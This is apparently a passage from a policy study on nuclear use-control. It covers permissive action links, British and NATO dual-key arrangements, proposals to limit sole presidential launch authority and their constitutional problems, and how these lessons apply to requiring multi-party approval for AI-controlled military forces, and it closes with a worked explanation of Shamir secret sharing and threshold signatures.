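The American navy did without such locks for longer. A submarine at sea is hard to capture and has no foreign crew, so the fears that led to the PAL in Europe hardly applied. It is also hard to reach by radio. Bellovin notes that extremely low frequency signals, which can reach a submerged submarine, carry about one bit a minute. A twelve-digit code is about 40 bits long, so it would take about 40 minutes to send by that channel alone. The navy had still added a use-control system to its submarine missiles by 1997. This fits the later of the two accounts of whether crews can launch without codes from ashore.

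The Soviet Union declined PAL technology when the United States offered it in 1971, preferring to rely on people. Bellovin describes a Soviet system of three-party control, in which the military, the KGB and a political officer each had a part. Because these were separate organisations with reasons to watch one another, collusion was harder than it would be between two officers of the same unit. But all three answered to the Communist Party's leadership, so the arrangement guarded against mutiny without limiting the leaders themselves.

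Britain's nuclear weapons, all of which are now on submarines, have no PALs. In 2007 the BBC reported that a submarine commander could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister. The defence ministry replied that PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant", because launching a Trident missile takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, who would first have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007).

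Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, traces the absence of PALs to a more basic reason, Britain's "last resort" policy. Gower is a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the ministry. Britain is small enough that a surprise attack could kill the prime minister and every deputy, and destroy the means of sending an order. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter telling the commander of each missile submarine what to do in that case. The commander may open it only after a long series of checks confirms that Britain has been devastated. If the missiles needed a code from London, the commander could not follow an instruction to fire them, so the submarine sails with everything it needs to launch.

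Britain instead uses procedures to guard against an unauthorized launch. Two people handle the prime minister's order at every stage. On board the submarine, two officers, neither of whom may be the commanding officer, authenticate the order and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. In peacetime the missiles have no targets loaded and are at several days' notice to fire.

Gower and the ministry both argue against a lock, but for different reasons. Gower accepts that a lock would constrain the crew, and says that Britain cannot accept this constraint after its government has been destroyed. The ministry maintained that the crew made a lock unnecessary, because a commander who wanted to launch without orders would need the help of many people, any of whom could refuse. The ministry's argument is plausible for a submarine with 150 people on board, but it doesn't justify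 leaving the lock off an AI force, which has no crew who could refuse.

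## Nuclear missiles that needed both British and American keys

From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American-built nuclear missiles that could be launched only if both governments consented, and neither could order the other to do so. An arrangement in which two governments must each act before anyone can use a shared weapon is called dual key. It is much closer to concurrent approval than the two-person rule is, because the key holders serve separate authorities, whereas the officers who launch a Minuteman missile all answer to one president.

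### The Thor agreement

In March 1957 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and President Eisenhower agreed in principle that the United States would supply Britain with Thor, a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead 1,500 miles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes the long negotiations over control that followed. The Labour opposition complained that the government had too little control over American nuclear operations in Britain, and ministers asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which strengthened the ministers' bargaining position by making the American government impatient to station missiles in Europe.

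The two governments signed the agreement on 22 February 1958. Any launch would require a "joint decision" that took into account the circumstances and NATO's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. Under a second document, secret at the time, the president and prime minister would reach that decision by speaking to each other personally. This was the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), known as the Murphy–Dean agreement after its negotiators. Later presidents and prime ministers updated and reaffirmed it (Jones, 2024, *A matter of joint decision*).

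Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the missiles, which stood in groups of three at sites around four main bases. American officers kept custody of the warheads. A launch required an order from each country. The US Strategic Air Command would send one to the American officer, and the Air Ministry in London would send the other to the RAF crew through Bomber Command, which ran Britain's nuclear force.

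The countdown took about 15 minutes. The crew rolled back the missile's shelter, raised the missile and fuelled it, and the officers turned their keys only after receiving authenticated launch codes. The RAF officer's key controlled the launch and the American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither officer could launch an armed missile alone.

### Weaknesses in the Thor system

Planners first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have given the United States much more control over them. But preparing the missiles would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, depending on where the warheads were, and British intelligence expected at most 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. From May 1960 the warheads therefore stayed on the missiles. A letter to the US secretary of state that month objected that "the only real control" left to the United States was one of the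 two firing keys, and that Britain, which had the other, could equally claim custody.

The keys themselves had flaws. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force began correcting the fault in every missile. Another launch officer told Twigge and Scott that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses rather than exploit them. The Thors never received the coded locks that the United States was developing for its weapons in Europe, so anyone who got past the American key faced no further barrier.

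Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missiles during a crisis. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal, because only one American took part in a launch. The United States therefore had the weaker veto, even though it owned the warheads.

### The alert of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis showed that the two keys controlled few of the steps toward war. On 27 October 1962 Macmillan told the head of the RAF that Bomber Command should be ready to act, but that he wanted no overt preparations and no alert. At 1 p.m. its commander, Sir Kenneth Cross, raised its alert level anyway, and during the crisis 59 of the 60 Thors were 15 minutes from launch. Cross was allowed to order that level of alert without asking a minister, and Twigge and Scott find no evidence that he exceeded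 his authority. He apparently did not consult the Americans either. Their officers in Britain must have known about the alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found no sign that senior officials in Washington did.

Britain and the United States had to decide jointly to launch the missiles, but not to prepare them. Anyone who writes an approval rule for an AI force will have to decide whether the force needs approval to deploy or only to attack.

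Britain's key also gave it no say in how the United States handled the crisis. President Kennedy promised to tell Macmillan before taking drastic action, but the head of the Foreign Office warned ministers that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision if that would help the Soviet Union to back down, but Kennedy put him off. Macmillan could have kept the Thors out of a war, but the United States could have fought without them because it had an estimated 5,000 nuclear warheads able to strike the Soviet Union.

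### Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

Most NATO members refused to host such missiles, some for fear of antagonising the Soviet Union and others for fear of opposition at home, according to *Turkish-American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Seydi, 2010). Besides Britain, only Italy and Turkey accepted. Italy received 30 Jupiters, which were similar to Thor, and Turkey received 15. These missiles came under NATO's supreme commander, an American general.

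Italy and Turkey had different degrees of technical control over the Jupiter missiles they hosted. *History*, an account of the Jupiter programme, records that the Italian air force had taken over all ten of its launch positions by June 1961. Italy's missiles had a two-key system, and an Italian government review, summarised by the National Security Archive, described their use as "subject to the consensus of both Governments". *History* adds that American crews manned the missiles in Turkey at first, so Turkey's part in a launch must then have depended more on the agreement than on any Turkish officer's key.

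American officials worried that Turkey might fire the missiles on its own. The National Security Archive reports that Henry Owen of the State Department warned that Turkey would gain a lasting power to start a general war "in haste or error". Another official asked the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to make sure the Turks could not use the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was applying the best feasible controls, which probably meant the two-key system already used in Italy.

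Kennedy did not think this was enough. On 22 October 1962, hours before he announced the blockade of Cuba, he worried that officers at the Jupiter sites might fire the missiles in response to a limited Soviet attack. The Joint Chiefs objected that standing orders already forbade a launch without the president's approval. Kennedy wanted to guard against his own officers as well as the Turks, so he insisted on a new order, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs sent it within the hour. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* recounts that the order required the American custodians to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried to fire them without the president's authorization.

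Kennedy then secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey. Burr and Nuti report in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that only nine American officials knew of the promise. The host countries could veto firing the missiles, but Kennedy bargained them away without asking the hosts.

He still needed their cooperation afterwards. State Department officials warned that withdrawing the Jupiters without the hosts' consent would leave the United States open to the charge of breaking its agreements. The hosts had also seen their share in controlling the missiles as a sign of their standing in the alliance. Italy's defence minister accepted the withdrawal but called it a "graphic step backward" for his country's part in nuclear deterrence. Turkey asked to provide full crews for the American missile submarines that would replace the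 Jupiters. Washington refused, but promised more military aid and sent a submarine to visit a Turkish port. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down in April 1963.

### Cruise missiles and a promise

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 464 American cruise missiles in five European countries unless arms talks made them unnecessary. Britain agreed to take 160, which the United States would own and operate. No British officer would hold a key. British ministers relied instead on a 1951 understanding, restated in a 1952 joint communiqué, that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency "would be a matter for joint decision".

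William Rodgers, a former defence minister who had supported NATO's plan, attacked this arrangement in a House of Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1983). He wanted each government to send its own decision through its own personnel before anyone could launch or arm a missile. Rodgers pointed out that the Thor agreement had covered the decision to launch, whereas the older understanding mentioned only the use of bases, which left unclear whether it covered launching and arming missiles. Peter Blaker, the minister who replied, would not go into detail. Another member, David Penhaligon, feared that a "maverick President" could fire the missiles whatever Britain wanted, and argued that the prime minister needed a physical means of preventing a launch.

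Blaker answered that every dual-key system had required the host to own the missile, aircraft or gun that delivered the warhead. Britain would therefore have to buy the missiles and find more than 1,000 extra service personnel. He later put the cost of a British-owned force at about £1 billion over ten years, according to Hansard. Penhaligon had already said that such a sum looked small beside the £10 billion Britain planned to spend on Trident, its new submarine missile. Rodgers doubted that the United States would still insist on a purchase, and Blaker admitted that the government had not asked.

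A month later Margaret Thatcher and her senior ministers discussed the question in private. The minutes, in the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), show that their main concern was the alliance. Europeans wanted the missiles partly to tie the United States more firmly to their defence, and asking for a key would suggest that Britain now wanted to restrain the Americans. It could also damage American cooperation on Trident. The minutes record no objection on grounds of cost.

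If Britain got a key, Italy would press for one too. West Germany had agreed to take missiles only if at least one other European country took them on similar terms, and for domestic political reasons it could not accept even an indirect share in controlling weapons able to reach the Soviet Union. A British key might therefore have caused NATO's whole plan to fail.

Ministers also thought it "hardly conceivable" that a president would ignore the understanding. A president who expected Britain to refuse had plenty of other weapons. This is a reasonable argument that a key would have added little to Britain's safety in an ordinary crisis. But it also means that a key would have restricted the United States military very little, and it does not answer Penhaligon, who worried about a president who would break the promise.

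The government did try to strengthen the promise. Ministers considered sending the prime minister's consent to the base separately, through British channels, so that an order to fire would be invalid without it. They also planned to raise the British share of the force manning and guarding the missiles to as much as two thirds. They noted that the missiles could not deploy without the RAF's active cooperation.

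British negotiators wanted both governments to have to approve moving the missiles off their bases, as well as launching them. The Americans resisted because their rules let military commanders move weapons to protect them from attack. Thatcher kept the demand but was willing to let NATO's commander disperse the missiles in an emergency. The same dispute over when approval was needed might have arisen over Cross's alert, but nobody in Washington noticed it.

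In a December letter (10 Downing Street, 1983), Thatcher told a member of Parliament that President Reagan had made clear the arrangements were "tantamount to a veto". By then, public discussion had blurred the difference between a promise not to launch without British agreement and a physical second key. When the government declared that nobody would launch the missiles without the prime minister's agreement, NZPA-Reuter's *'Dual key' for U.K. cruises* used "dual key" for a system that had no second key. Officials also used the term loosely. Blaker told the Commons that dual key did not necessarily involve physical locks.

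The difference would have mattered if a president had broken the promise. The president would have needed an RAF crew's cooperation to launch a Thor against Britain's wishes, but American crews could have launched a cruise missile by themselves unless the British guards intervened.

Neither a key nor a promise gave the two governments more time to reach a joint decision. In the House of Lords, Lord Balogh suggested it was naive to think two governments could exercise joint political control under nuclear attack. According to Hansard, the minister replying declined to discuss the point.

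### American bombs in Europe today

The United States still keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, and allied aircraft would carry some of them in a war. Britain is about to join this arrangement. In June 2025 it announced that it would buy twelve F-35A jets and equip them with American B61-12 bombs, which will stay in American custody until the president releases them, according to Policy Exchange's *Resolution Tempered With Restraint*. As with Thor, the delivery system will be British and the warhead American.

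The bombs now have permissive action links, so enforcing the requirement for the president's consent no longer depends on one officer with a key. An ally can withhold its consent because it controls its own pilots, whom the president cannot order to take off. NATO also says that a nuclear mission needs explicit political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, to which every member except France belongs, and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. As far as is publicly known, the bombs' locks do not depend on the group's approval. That requirement is a promise, as the understanding on cruise missiles was. The United States also has its own aircraft that can carry the bombs.

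### Seizure, withdrawal and the value of an ally

A determined host country could have taken the weapons by force. After the 1960 inspection of American weapons in Europe, congressional staff warned that leaders of a coup in Turkey might seize some of them. The danger seemed real again in 1975, when Turkey began closing American bases after Congress cut off its military aid. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs mentioned that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the weapons storage sites. The defense secretary, James Schlesinger, planned to get the weapons out without a confrontation by telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake. In 2019, when relations with Turkey were again poor, the National Security Archive put the number of American bombs at Incirlik air base at 50. A code lock would make stolen bombs very hard to use, but it would not stop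 a host from surrounding the base and holding them.

The United States had an easier way around a British veto, because the Murphy–Dean agreement let it withdraw its air force units from Britain and station them elsewhere. The agreement also placed no limit on American forces outside Britain. Britain could therefore delay an American attack or make it less convenient by refusing consent, but it could not forbid the attack.

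A host that seized American weapons would have lost American protection, and a president who launched from British soil against Britain's wishes could have expected to lose the bases. The threat of these losses discouraged each government from breaking a written promise as well as from bypassing a key, which helps to explain why Thatcher's ministers thought they could manage without a key. But it could deter only a president who still valued the alliance, and Penhaligon's maverick president might not have.

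## Proposals to require a second approval for a presidential nuclear order

The president alone decides whether the United States launches a nuclear attack. Nobody else in the country can forbid one, and neither could Britain, though it could refuse to take part. Since the 1970s, some lawmakers and scholars have wanted to require someone else's approval for first use, meaning a nuclear attack on an enemy that has not used nuclear weapons.

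### How a president orders a nuclear strike

If warning systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who assess the threat and explain the options. A president who wants to strike first can ask for the same advice but, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not need anyone's agreement.

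The president then chooses a plan. A military aide who is always close by carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared attacks. Strategic Command can draw up a different plan if there is time. A duty officer at the Pentagon then reads out a sequence of letters, and the president answers using the identification card, nicknamed the "biscuit". Blair and colleagues point out that the caller may be the next surviving member of the chain of command instead of the president.

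Military commanders then send the order to the crews. According to Brookings (2020), the defense secretary or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president but would have no right to reject it. General Milley told Congress in 2021 that as chairman of the Joint Chiefs he was in the "chain of communication", not the "chain of command". He would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed. The Congressional Research Service expects an officer's doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a revised order more often than to a refusal.

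The main reason for this arrangement is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." Sole authority also keeps the decision away from the military, which the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* considers an advantage.

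Speed matters much less when the United States strikes first, because it chooses when to attack. The president would still use the same procedure, and apart from the laws of armed conflict, there is no legal barrier to first use.

### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major and Vietnam veteran, was training to become a Minuteman launch officer. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

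The question was reasonable that year because the Watergate scandal was engulfing President Nixon. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) describes Nixon as depressed and often drinking before his resignation, and repeats a report that he told his secretary of state, "we've got to nuke Vietnam".

The Air Force took Hering off the course and moved to discharge him. It argued at a board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and his career ended after more than 20 years.

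The Air Force could not have reassured Hering, because no step in the procedure tests the president's judgment. But launch officers are badly placed to test it themselves. They see only a coded message, and the missiles would be useless as a deterrent if every crew demanded proof that the president was sane. Reformers have therefore looked for someone in Washington who could question the president before the order goes out.

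### Certification by two cabinet members

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing on the president's nuclear authority, the first by either chamber's foreign relations committee since 1976. Five days later Betts and Waxman (2017) published *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, which presented a proposal from a study group at Columbia University.

Betts and Waxman would keep the existing authentication and add two certifications. The defense secretary would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it came from the commander in chief. The attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could appoint a designee. The rule would cover only first use and would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack". Betts and Waxman do not specify whether a non-nuclear attack would count, or who would decide that an attack was under way.

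Betts and Waxman present the rule as protecting the president's authority as well as limiting it. A president might order a first strike without proper advice, and the military might simply comply. Officers might also refuse a justified order because they doubted its authenticity or objected to it morally. Betts and Waxman think that depending on disobedience is unreliable and damages civilian control. If the law required certificates, an officer who refused an order without them would be obeying the law. An aide or hacker who injected a false order would also have to deceive two more officials.

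The attorney general's certificate would be the more demanding one. In a Princeton Alumni Weekly *Q&A*, Bruce Blair discussed a proposal involving the same two officials. He said the attorney general would have to certify that the strike was proportional and not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would be enough. A lawyer could hardly judge the alternatives without military advice.

Both officials also serve the president, who can dismiss them, so the proposal is multi-party authorization within one branch of government rather than concurrent approval. It would still require two people, who could ask for reasons, to approve a launch order before it was carried out. The existing procedure does not guarantee that anyone with the power to refuse is involved.

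No administration is known to have adopted the idea, but a bill in Congress, the *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), contains a reduced version of it. *Rep. Peters Introduces Bill to Limit the President's Authority* (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, 2025) explains that the defense secretary alone would certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. The president could still defend the country and its allies from nuclear attack. The bill went to two House committees in May 2025, and there is no sign that either has acted. Peters argued for it again after the attack on Iran in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* (2026).

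### A declaration of war before first use

Other proposals would give the decision to Congress. As Whitlark (2019) notes, Senator William Fulbright tried in 1972 to prohibit the president from using nuclear forces unless Congress had declared war. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu revived the idea in a September 2016 bill, while Barack Obama was president. They reintroduced it in January 2017, four days after Donald Trump first took office, and have done so several times since.

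The latest U.S. Senate proposal, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would bar the government from spending money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war and the declaration "expressly authorizes such strike". An ordinary authorization to use force, which Congress has used instead of formal declarations since 1942, would not be enough.

Blair called the bill a good step but worried that a president might recklessly decide to use nuclear weapons during a war that drags on for years. The requirement for express authorization partly meets this concern, because a declaration of war alone would not permit a nuclear strike. But Congress could give that permission at the start of the war, in a moment of anger or fear, and the president could use it years later.

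The bill's exception for responding to an attack is narrow. A strike does not count as first use if the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or certain allies. Read strictly, this would forbid a launch while enemy missiles were still in the air, which Betts and Waxman would allow. It also requires confirmation from both officials in the emergency when they are hardest to reach. The bill names no substitutes, so if the first explosions killed both, retaliation would depend on how quickly their successors took over.

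The proposals would also affect American strategy differently. Betts and Waxman point out that the United States and NATO have always kept the option of using nuclear weapons first. Their rule would still let a president do so quickly and in secret. Markey and Lieu's bill would usually reveal the plan to an enemy through a debate in Congress, so in practice the country would come close to renouncing first use. Supporters may welcome that result, but allies who rely on the threat would not. Whitlark urges caution before Congress legislates at all.

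Some critics of sole authority thought the Iran war strengthened their case. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that may lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. But the Senate bill and its House counterpart appear to have gone no further than referral to committee, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

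### Who decides in other nuclear states

Public information about other countries is incomplete, and their practice may differ from their official doctrine. Russia's published policy gives the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases like the president's, but outside experts disagree about whether either must cooperate before an order can be carried out.

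In Britain, only the prime minister can authorize a nuclear attack. Former officials have suggested that the head of the armed forces would block an order from a prime minister who had gone mad, but no published rule grants that power.

India and Pakistan have created councils to decide on nuclear use. India announced in 2003 that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister could authorize it, but did not explain whether the prime minister could overrule the other members. Pakistan's prime minister chairs a National Command Authority of senior ministers and military commanders. Formally, this shares the decision more widely than the American system does, but many analysts believe that the army would make the decision in practice.

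None of these four countries is known to give its legislature or courts a vote on a particular strike, so a law like Markey and Lieu's would have no obvious foreign model.

### The constitutional dispute

The Constitution does not settle who may decide to use nuclear weapons. Article II makes the president commander in chief, and defenders of sole presidential authority argue that a commander chooses the weapons and targets in a war. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that Congress may pass any law needed to wage war except one that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns".

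They also rely on the theory of the unitary executive. Article II vests the executive power in one president, and the theory holds that everyone else in the executive branch acts under the president's direction, so Congress cannot authorize a cabinet member to block a presidential order. This objection applies most strongly to certification. Betts and Waxman answer that their rule would ensure that the president's commands "are properly carried out". That is a good defence of the certificate of validity, because a president has no interest in officers obeying a forged order, but a weaker one of the certificate of legality, which could stop an order that the president had certainly given.

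Supporters of limits argue from Article I that using nuclear weapons first starts a war, and only Congress may declare one. Congress also pays for the weapons and can attach conditions to the money. Its power to make rules for the armed forces arguably extends to how they accept orders. Past court rulings also support the case for limits. A Congressional Research Service report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *CRS Views Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations* found that no court had ever struck down a statute for intruding on the president's authority as commander in chief, while courts had rejected presidential claims that went against Congress.

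The usual legal guide is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential actions into three groups:

- With Congress's authorization, the president's power is at its greatest.
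- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and Congress's inaction may in practice invite the president to act.
- Against Congress's will, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The president can then win only if the Constitution gives that power to the president exclusively.

Congress has never forbidden first use and has paid for the weapons and the command system for decades, which helps the president's legal position. Justice Felix Frankfurter added in the same case that a long, unbroken executive practice that Congress knew about and never questioned can become a "gloss" on the president's powers. Anderson explains that the executive branch relies heavily on this idea to justify military action without Congress. The idea fits first use less well, because presidents have long held this authority without exercising it,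 and the only nuclear attacks in history took place in a war that Congress had declared.

Markey and Lieu's bill would move an unapproved first strike into Jackson's third group. The president would probably lose there, but in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Supreme Court let the president disregard a statute about how passports record a birth in Jerusalem, holding that only the president may recognise foreign governments. Government lawyers would argue that command in battle likewise belongs only to the president.

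Much would then depend on whether a nuclear strike starts a war or is one more decision within it. Congress has a much stronger claim if the country is at peace. During a war, such as the one with Iran, a president could describe the strike as a choice of weapon.

### Why members of Congress cannot easily hold a key

A simpler law might let the president strike first only with the consent of the Speaker of the House and the majority leader of the Senate. Neither answers to the president, so this would be much closer to concurrent approval than the attorney general's certificate is. The law would also be far easier to challenge in court.

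*INS v. Chadha*, the ruling that casts doubt on the War Powers Resolution's veto, concerned a law that let either house of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision to allow a deportable person to stay in the country. The Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" because it bypassed the normal process for making law. A 1991 case involved an arrangement even more like a congressional key. Congress had given a board of nine of its members a veto over the authority that ran Washington's airports, and the Court struck that down too. The Court is therefore unlikely to let two congressional leaders veto a military order.

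Congress could avoid this problem by passing a law, before any crisis, that bars a first strike without a declaration of war. Both houses would have to pass the declaration and present it to the president, so members would act only as legislators. The president could still object that the condition interfered with command, but *Chadha* would not be an obstacle.

Requiring a declaration of war first would also make it much easier for Congress to prevent an attack. At present, 34 senators can keep a war going by upholding the president's veto. With this requirement, a majority of either house could refuse the declaration, and under the Senate's present rules, 41 senators could block it by refusing to end debate.

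However, Congress would first have to enact the condition, and a president could veto that too. Anderson notes that the incoming Democratic majorities will be too small to override a veto. Congress may have a better chance if it adds the condition to a bill the president needs. In Trump's first term, a coalition in Congress failed to override his veto of a measure on the war in Yemen. The coalition later added limits on certain activities to annual defense legislation, which he accepted to get the funding and powers he wanted.

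Some people think *Chadha* leaves room for a veto in matters of war. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, argues that the June 2026 resolution on Iran was legally binding. No court has ruled on this. According to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), the White House also argued that hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, so there were no forces to withdraw. American bombing resumed within weeks. Even a binding resolution might have achieved little if the president could decide whether hostilities were still under way.

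### Applying these arguments to AI forces

Congress would have a stronger legal position if it set limits on AI forces before paying for them. Mulligan writes in *Can Congress Limit the President’s Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?* that the difficult constitutional question concerns limits on weapons "already in the military arsenal". Congress could refuse to buy armed machines unless they had a lock that required approval from several authorities. Once a president commanded such a force, government lawyers could more easily argue that a new lock interfered with that command.

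The objections based on *Chadha* and the unitary executive largely apply to AI forces too. Giving members of Congress keys to an AI force would be constitutionally risky, and giving one to a cabinet member could be challenged on the ground that nobody in the executive branch may overrule the president. Chase's distinction also limits what any law could require. Congress could plausibly require its approval for starting a war or for using an AI force inside the United States, where it also has the power to set the terms for calling out the militia. Requiring its approval for each target would look like running the campaign.

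A law on nuclear weapons can easily specify which use needs approval, because nobody has used one in war since 1945 and a first use would be unmistakable. Armed drones attack targets routinely, so a law on AI forces would have to define which uses need approval. It could not safely rely on the executive branch's definition of war. According to Anderson, the executive accepts that Congress must approve a "war", but generally takes this to mean prolonged and substantial fighting that typically exposes American personnel to significant risk. An AI force could fight for months without putting any Americans at risk, so under that definition a president might never need Congress's approval to use one, however many people it killed. A better trigger would be the amount of force used or the harm expected from it.

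The exception for self-defence would need equal care. The Iran resolution, U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026), exempted forces needed to protect the United States or a partner from "imminent attack". Some such exception is unavoidable, because an AI force may have to shoot down incoming drones within seconds. But if the president alone judges what is imminent, the exception could also cover an offensive.

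Federal courts have usually avoided disputes over war powers, so a president who ignored a law requiring a second approval might never face a ruling. In a nuclear crisis, senior officers would have to enforce the law by refusing any order that lacked the second approval. An AI force would have fewer officers in a position to refuse, so Congress would need the machines themselves to check for the approval.

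## Threshold keys: mathematics, uses and failures

A machine can check for several approvals by counting separate signatures or by accepting one signature that several key holders must make together. Both methods are in everyday use outside the armed forces, and their failures are instructive.

Cutting a code into pieces makes it easier for anyone who holds a piece to guess the rest. Some early permissive action links had a four-digit combination split between two people, so either person could have opened the lock by trying at most 100 combinations instead of 10,000. In 1979 the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley separately found ways to divide a secret without this weakness. In Shamir's method, a person with too few pieces knows no more about the secret than a person with none.

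### Dividing a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open but each of the other six scientists can. There are 462 possible groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

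Shamir replaced the locks with arithmetic. In a threshold scheme, also written k-of-n, any k of n key holders can act together and fewer than k cannot. Suppose the secret is the number 11 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 21 becomes 4. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line 11 + 5x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Each holder receives its value at another point, called a share:

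- at x = 1, 11 + 5 = 16;
- at x = 2, 11 + 10 = 21, which becomes 4;
- at x = 3, 11 + 15 = 26, which becomes 9.

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the line changes by 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step to x = 0 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. The holders of 16 and 9 get the same answer, because their shares differ by −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps, which again gives a slope of 5.

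A single holder learns nothing about the secret. The holder of 16 knows that the line passes through 16 at x = 1 but does not know its slope. A secret of 3 would mean a slope of 13, and a secret of 12 would mean a slope of 4. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. The remainders are essential because in ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, the holder would know that the secret was less than 16.

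Real systems replace 17 with a prime number of nearly 80 digits, so guessing is hopeless. For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line, q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹, where a₀ is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Any k points determine the curve, but k − 1 points leave every value of a₀ possible.

Shamir recommended issuing 2k − 1 shares. A 3-of-5 scheme, for example, still works after an accident destroys two shares, and still protects the secret after a thief steals two. The dealer can also periodically issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new curve through it. Old shares cannot be combined with new ones, so a thief has to steal k shares between one change and the next.

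The guarantee depends on the dealer following the procedure correctly. Schneier warns in *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* that the scheme is only as good as the random numbers behind the coefficients. The basic version also assumes that the holders are honest. If the second holder in the example handed over 5 instead of 4, the slope would come out as 6 and the secret as 10, with no sign of an error. Later schemes add a way to check each share.

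### Signing without a complete key

Shamir suggested using the method to sign company cheques. Three executives would insert magnetic cards into a machine, which would rebuild the company's signature key, sign the cheque and destroy the key. But the whole key would briefly exist in one machine, and anyone who had tampered with that machine could copy the key and from then on sign cheques without the executives.

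A threshold signature avoids this, because the holders produce the signature without assembling the key. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a signature that any large enough group can create jointly but no smaller group can. The paper describes two ways to set one up. A trusted dealer can distribute the shares, but the dealer then knows the key. Or the holders can generate the key together, which is more secure but more complicated.

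The same small numbers show how joint generation works. Three holders each invent a private line, say 2 + x, 5 + x and 4 + 3x. Each sends every holder, including themselves, the value of their line at the recipient's point. The first holder receives 3, 6 and 7, and adds them to get 16. The others get 4 and 9 in the same way. The three totals are the shares of 11 + 5x, the sum of the three lines, but nobody has seen that line or the number 11.

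The holders can sign together because recovering the secret takes only multiplication and addition. With the first two shares, the secret is twice the first minus the second, or 32 − 4 = 28, which becomes 11. In Schnorr signatures, a common family, the signer multiplies the secret key by a number calculated partly from the message and adds a random number used only once. If the message's number is 3, the holders need 3 × 11 = 33, which becomes 16. The first holder calculates 3 × 2 × 16 = 96, which becomes 11, and the second calculates −3 × 4 = −12, which becomes 5. These add up to 16. Each holder also adds a fresh random number before releasing a result, because otherwise anyone could work backwards from the result to the share.

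The finished signature looks as if one signer had made it, so a machine needs only one public key to check it. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) distinguishes who approved an action from whether enough people did. Separate signatures show both, but a threshold signature by itself usually shows only that enough people approved.

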